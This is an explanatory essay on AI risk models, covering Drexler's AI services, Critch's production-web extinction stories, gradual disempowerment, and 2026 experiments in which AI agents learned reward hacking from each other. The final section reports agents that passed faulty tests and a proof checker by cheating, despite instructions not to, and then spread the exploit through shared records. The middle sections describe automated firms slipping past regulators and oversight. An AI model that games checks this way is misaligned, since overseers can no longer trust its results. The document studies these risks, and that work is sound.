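Christiano assumed that companies would build AIs with goals of their own. The engineer Eric Drexler thought they could get nearly all the benefits of AI without building such AIs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research. One of these services would be developing new ones.

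Drexler's main example was translation. A system might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any human translator has, and use all of it to translate texts. It would have no plans for the world and no reason to acquire more computers. He thought developers could offer services like this for almost every task, and coordinate them through other services, without building one agent that did everything.

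In Drexler's version of the intelligence explosion, AI researchers would automate their own work one task at a time, from testing a network to designing a new one, until AI was doing nearly all of it. Progress would then speed up across a whole industry without any system having to rewrite itself. This is close to Hanson's picture of many specialised parts improving each other in many places. But Drexler allowed that a company with much better private tools might pull far ahead of its competitors, so a world of services could still end in a local takeoff.

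Drexler also objected to the word "superpowers" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower only if it is much better at something than the rest of the world combined. The ability to break into any computer built in 2019 is enormous, but it may be of little use against computers that other AIs have secured. Drexler therefore wanted people to use AI services to prepare defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. Teams of AIs could invent attacks in simulations while other teams, with far more resources, worked out how to stop them.

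Drexler's plan also includes watching what untrustworthy groups can physically build, and stopping them if necessary. This might keep the peace without giving one AI control of the future, but somebody would have to run the surveillance. He said this raised constitutional questions that he could not settle in a brief analysis.

He named several other dangers of a world of services:

- People could use the services to build the dangerous agents that the services make unnecessary.
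- Criminals and hostile governments could use them to do harm on purpose.
- Companies could sell games, companions or news that people enjoy but that harm them.
- Several services could interact in such a way that together they behave like an agent nobody designed.

He thought open-ended agents that people deliberately built to make money would be particularly hard to deal with. Their owners might want the independence that makes the agents dangerous.

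A world of services might also be less varied than it sounds. Drexler pointed out that self-driving cars learn best when their makers pool data from all their cars. Something that happens to one car once in a hundred years happens nearly three times a day in a fleet of 100,000, so engineers soon learn how to deal with it. But each update goes to the whole fleet, so any fault in it affects every car.

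Companies have since found general agents much more useful than Drexler expected. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes AIs that move around the internet by themselves, carry out complex tasks and work as assistants or "virtual coworkers". Kolt analyses them using the economics of principals and agents, which Hanson favoured, and the law on people who act for others. Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as a service and use it for research one task at a time. But many of these services now run on the same general model, which weakens the separation that was supposed to make them safe.

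### Companies that stop needing people

Drexler also thought competition would give leaders little reason to hand their most important decisions to AI. He reasoned that good judgement matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI able to make an excellent decision could recommend it to a person instead. The AI researcher Andrew Critch expected competition to have the opposite effect. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI causes it.

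One account begins when technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and some chief executives let it run their companies. Companies that keep human managers are slower to make deals and begin to lose business. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start trading with one another, and others use robots to make almost anything they need. Before long these companies form a "production web" that can operate without any outside company. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

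People receive so many cheap goods that they find it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming them. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of the money. Even boards of directors are no longer sure whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

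Critch changed the details to show how little they mattered. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand better reports. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, which grow rich, so stricter countries give way. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to.

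For the same reason, aligning each company's AI with its owners might not be enough. Suppose a thousand companies can each earn an extra $1 million from a process that does $5 million of damage to the water supply, and all the companies' owners share the damage equally. A company that gives up the process loses $1 million and saves its own owners only $5,000, so a perfectly loyal AI might recommend carrying on. If every company carries on, each set of owners gains $1 million and suffers $5 million in damage. This is the same trap as in Alexander's fish-farm example, except that AI makes it work faster.

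Christiano did not think this was enough to explain extinction. An aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, but it would use its wealth for its shareholders, who want to survive. Their AIs could warn them about the water and help them negotiate a ban. Critch's story avoids this difficulty partly because its companies are not aligned. He describes their real objectives as large, opaque networks that training has tuned for productive business. The story therefore shows that many misaligned companies could be as dangerous as one misaligned AI. To show that aligned companies could also kill everyone, Critch would need to explain why their owners could not reach an agreement even with excellent advice.

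Critch kept the 2008 fear of a competitive world but dropped the idea that it must be slow. In his fastest version, automated organisations spread through the economy within a year by offering people free houses and food. Three of them then build factories that each produce five more like themselves a day. With enough materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three organisations avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it among themselves. Yudkowsky had already worried in 2008 that a community of AIs might make agreements that left humans out.

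Critch also imagined two countries whose computers watch for an attack and automatically retaliate with full force. In this scenario, one computer makes a mistake and everyone dies. Putting a person in charge of the launch does not help if that person has public orders to retaliate whenever the computer reports an attack. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would have to give them time and permission to doubt the computer.

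### When states and culture stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this argument from companies to the rest of society. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need people to keep them running. AI could remove that need, which would make voting and striking much less effective.

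In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because they earn money from work and because others earn a living growing, shipping and serving it. If AI takes over the work, the money goes elsewhere unless governments redistribute it, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year from workers and $10 billion from AI companies. A general strike could cost it about nine-tenths of its revenue. If workers later pay $10 billion and AI companies $1,000 billion, the same strike would cost it about 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to governments funded by oil, which are often less responsive to their citizens. A government with automated police would also have less to fear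 from protests.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that killed everyone who held it would soon disappear, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AIs that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later reproduce the persona with a little prompting.

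Trying to solve one of these problems may make another worse. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But then people depend on the government for food and rent just as it stops depending on them. If it also protects them from manipulative AI by deciding what they may read, it gains even more power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but no longer influence where society is going. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways than ever to make and share their art but little power over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need to live, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

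The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require a local takeoff, a plot by AIs or even an AI that disobeys its owner. It keeps the competitive pressure of Hanson's em economy, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss *The Age of Em* as earlier work on the subject. But ems are copies of people, with human wants and their own stake in property laws, while the AI workers in *Gradual Disempowerment* may have neither. Hanson also thought people could live off their investments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would protect people much if AIs make the business decisions, write the laws and staff the police.

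One objection is that people would have aligned AIs to advise them. These advisers could explain that a new law would weaken voters, or that a company's plan would leave its shareholders with no control. Millions of them could warn people years in advance and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the pace of events.

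This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without noticing, but it is less convincing as a reason to think they would keep it. In the example of the thousand companies, everyone can know about the damage, but the first company to stop would still lose money. Advisers could draft a treaty and check whether others obey it, but people must agree to it while they still have something to bargain with. Someone with no savings may also have a much weaker AI than the company or government on the other side.

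It is also unclear why humanity as a whole would lose power if AIs obeyed their owners, since the owners are people and would become enormously powerful. The danger would then be rule by a few, as in an AI-enabled coup, which is terrible for everyone else but leaves some humans in control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AIs would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to oversee. But if the AIs are aligned, their owners do not need to follow every decision, just as shareholders do not need to read every invoice. Their argument is stronger if alignment is imperfect, or if owners who keep some control lose business to those who hand it to AIs.

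States do not always stop serving people when they stop needing their taxes. Norway became rich from oil after 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. That suggests people should settle how to share AI's wealth before they lose their bargaining power. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, so its example is only a partial test.

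*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But mass unemployment might lead to riots, a collapse in demand or a ban on some uses of AI, any of which could slow progress and give people another chance. Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries that hold back on AI will lose ground to those that don't, so one country's ban would help only if its rivals did the same.

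"Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humanity's gradual loss of influence. It also quotes Critch's personal estimate, from 2024, of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result. Whether losing influence would lead to losing everything depends on how institutions would treat people they do not need, and history has few examples of institutions that could run without people.

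### Cheating in teams of AI agents

Researchers can at least test how AIs behave in groups. In November 2026 Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of whether AI agents learn cheating from each other. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, as when the police force in the earlier example makes burglaries harder to report.

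Vaid gave agents programming problems and had software test their answers. In some versions, one of the tests was faulty or contradicted another, so an honest program could not pass them all. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the agents were told not to get around the faulty test and could report it instead. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds. After each round, those in teams could see their teammates' submissions and whether the software had accepted them.

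In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Acceptance was not essential to cheating, since in another experiment 59 of 172 agents (34%) broke the rules even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every improper answer.

Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread.

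Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. A 2026 incident at Google DeepMind gives some evidence on the latter. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the fake proofs. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Of the 100 agents, 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

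Both cases look like small versions of Christiano's slow failure. The agents kept trying to get their answers accepted after acceptance had stopped being a sign of good work. The cases also show that a shared record is enough for many AIs to go wrong together, without a leader or a secret agreement.

The experiments are much less informative about a whole economy. The agents had no owners who could be sued, no customers to lose and no money to save, and they worked for a few rounds instead of years. Passing a faulty test is also very different from seeking power. A real company that cheats might face an audit or a prison sentence for its managers, but it might also make a fortune, a reward that Vaid's agents did not have. The experiments cannot show whether courts and competitors would stop bad behaviour from spreading or whether competition would spread it further.

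The first fourteen of Vaid's seventeen experiments also used a single model, so most of the agents were copies likely to react alike. Models from different companies reacted differently. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, it pointed out the faulty test in all 84 trials, while other models were much more likely to copy the cheat. An economy that used several kinds of model might therefore have some agents that report such problems, but it would lose that protection if most companies bought the same model.
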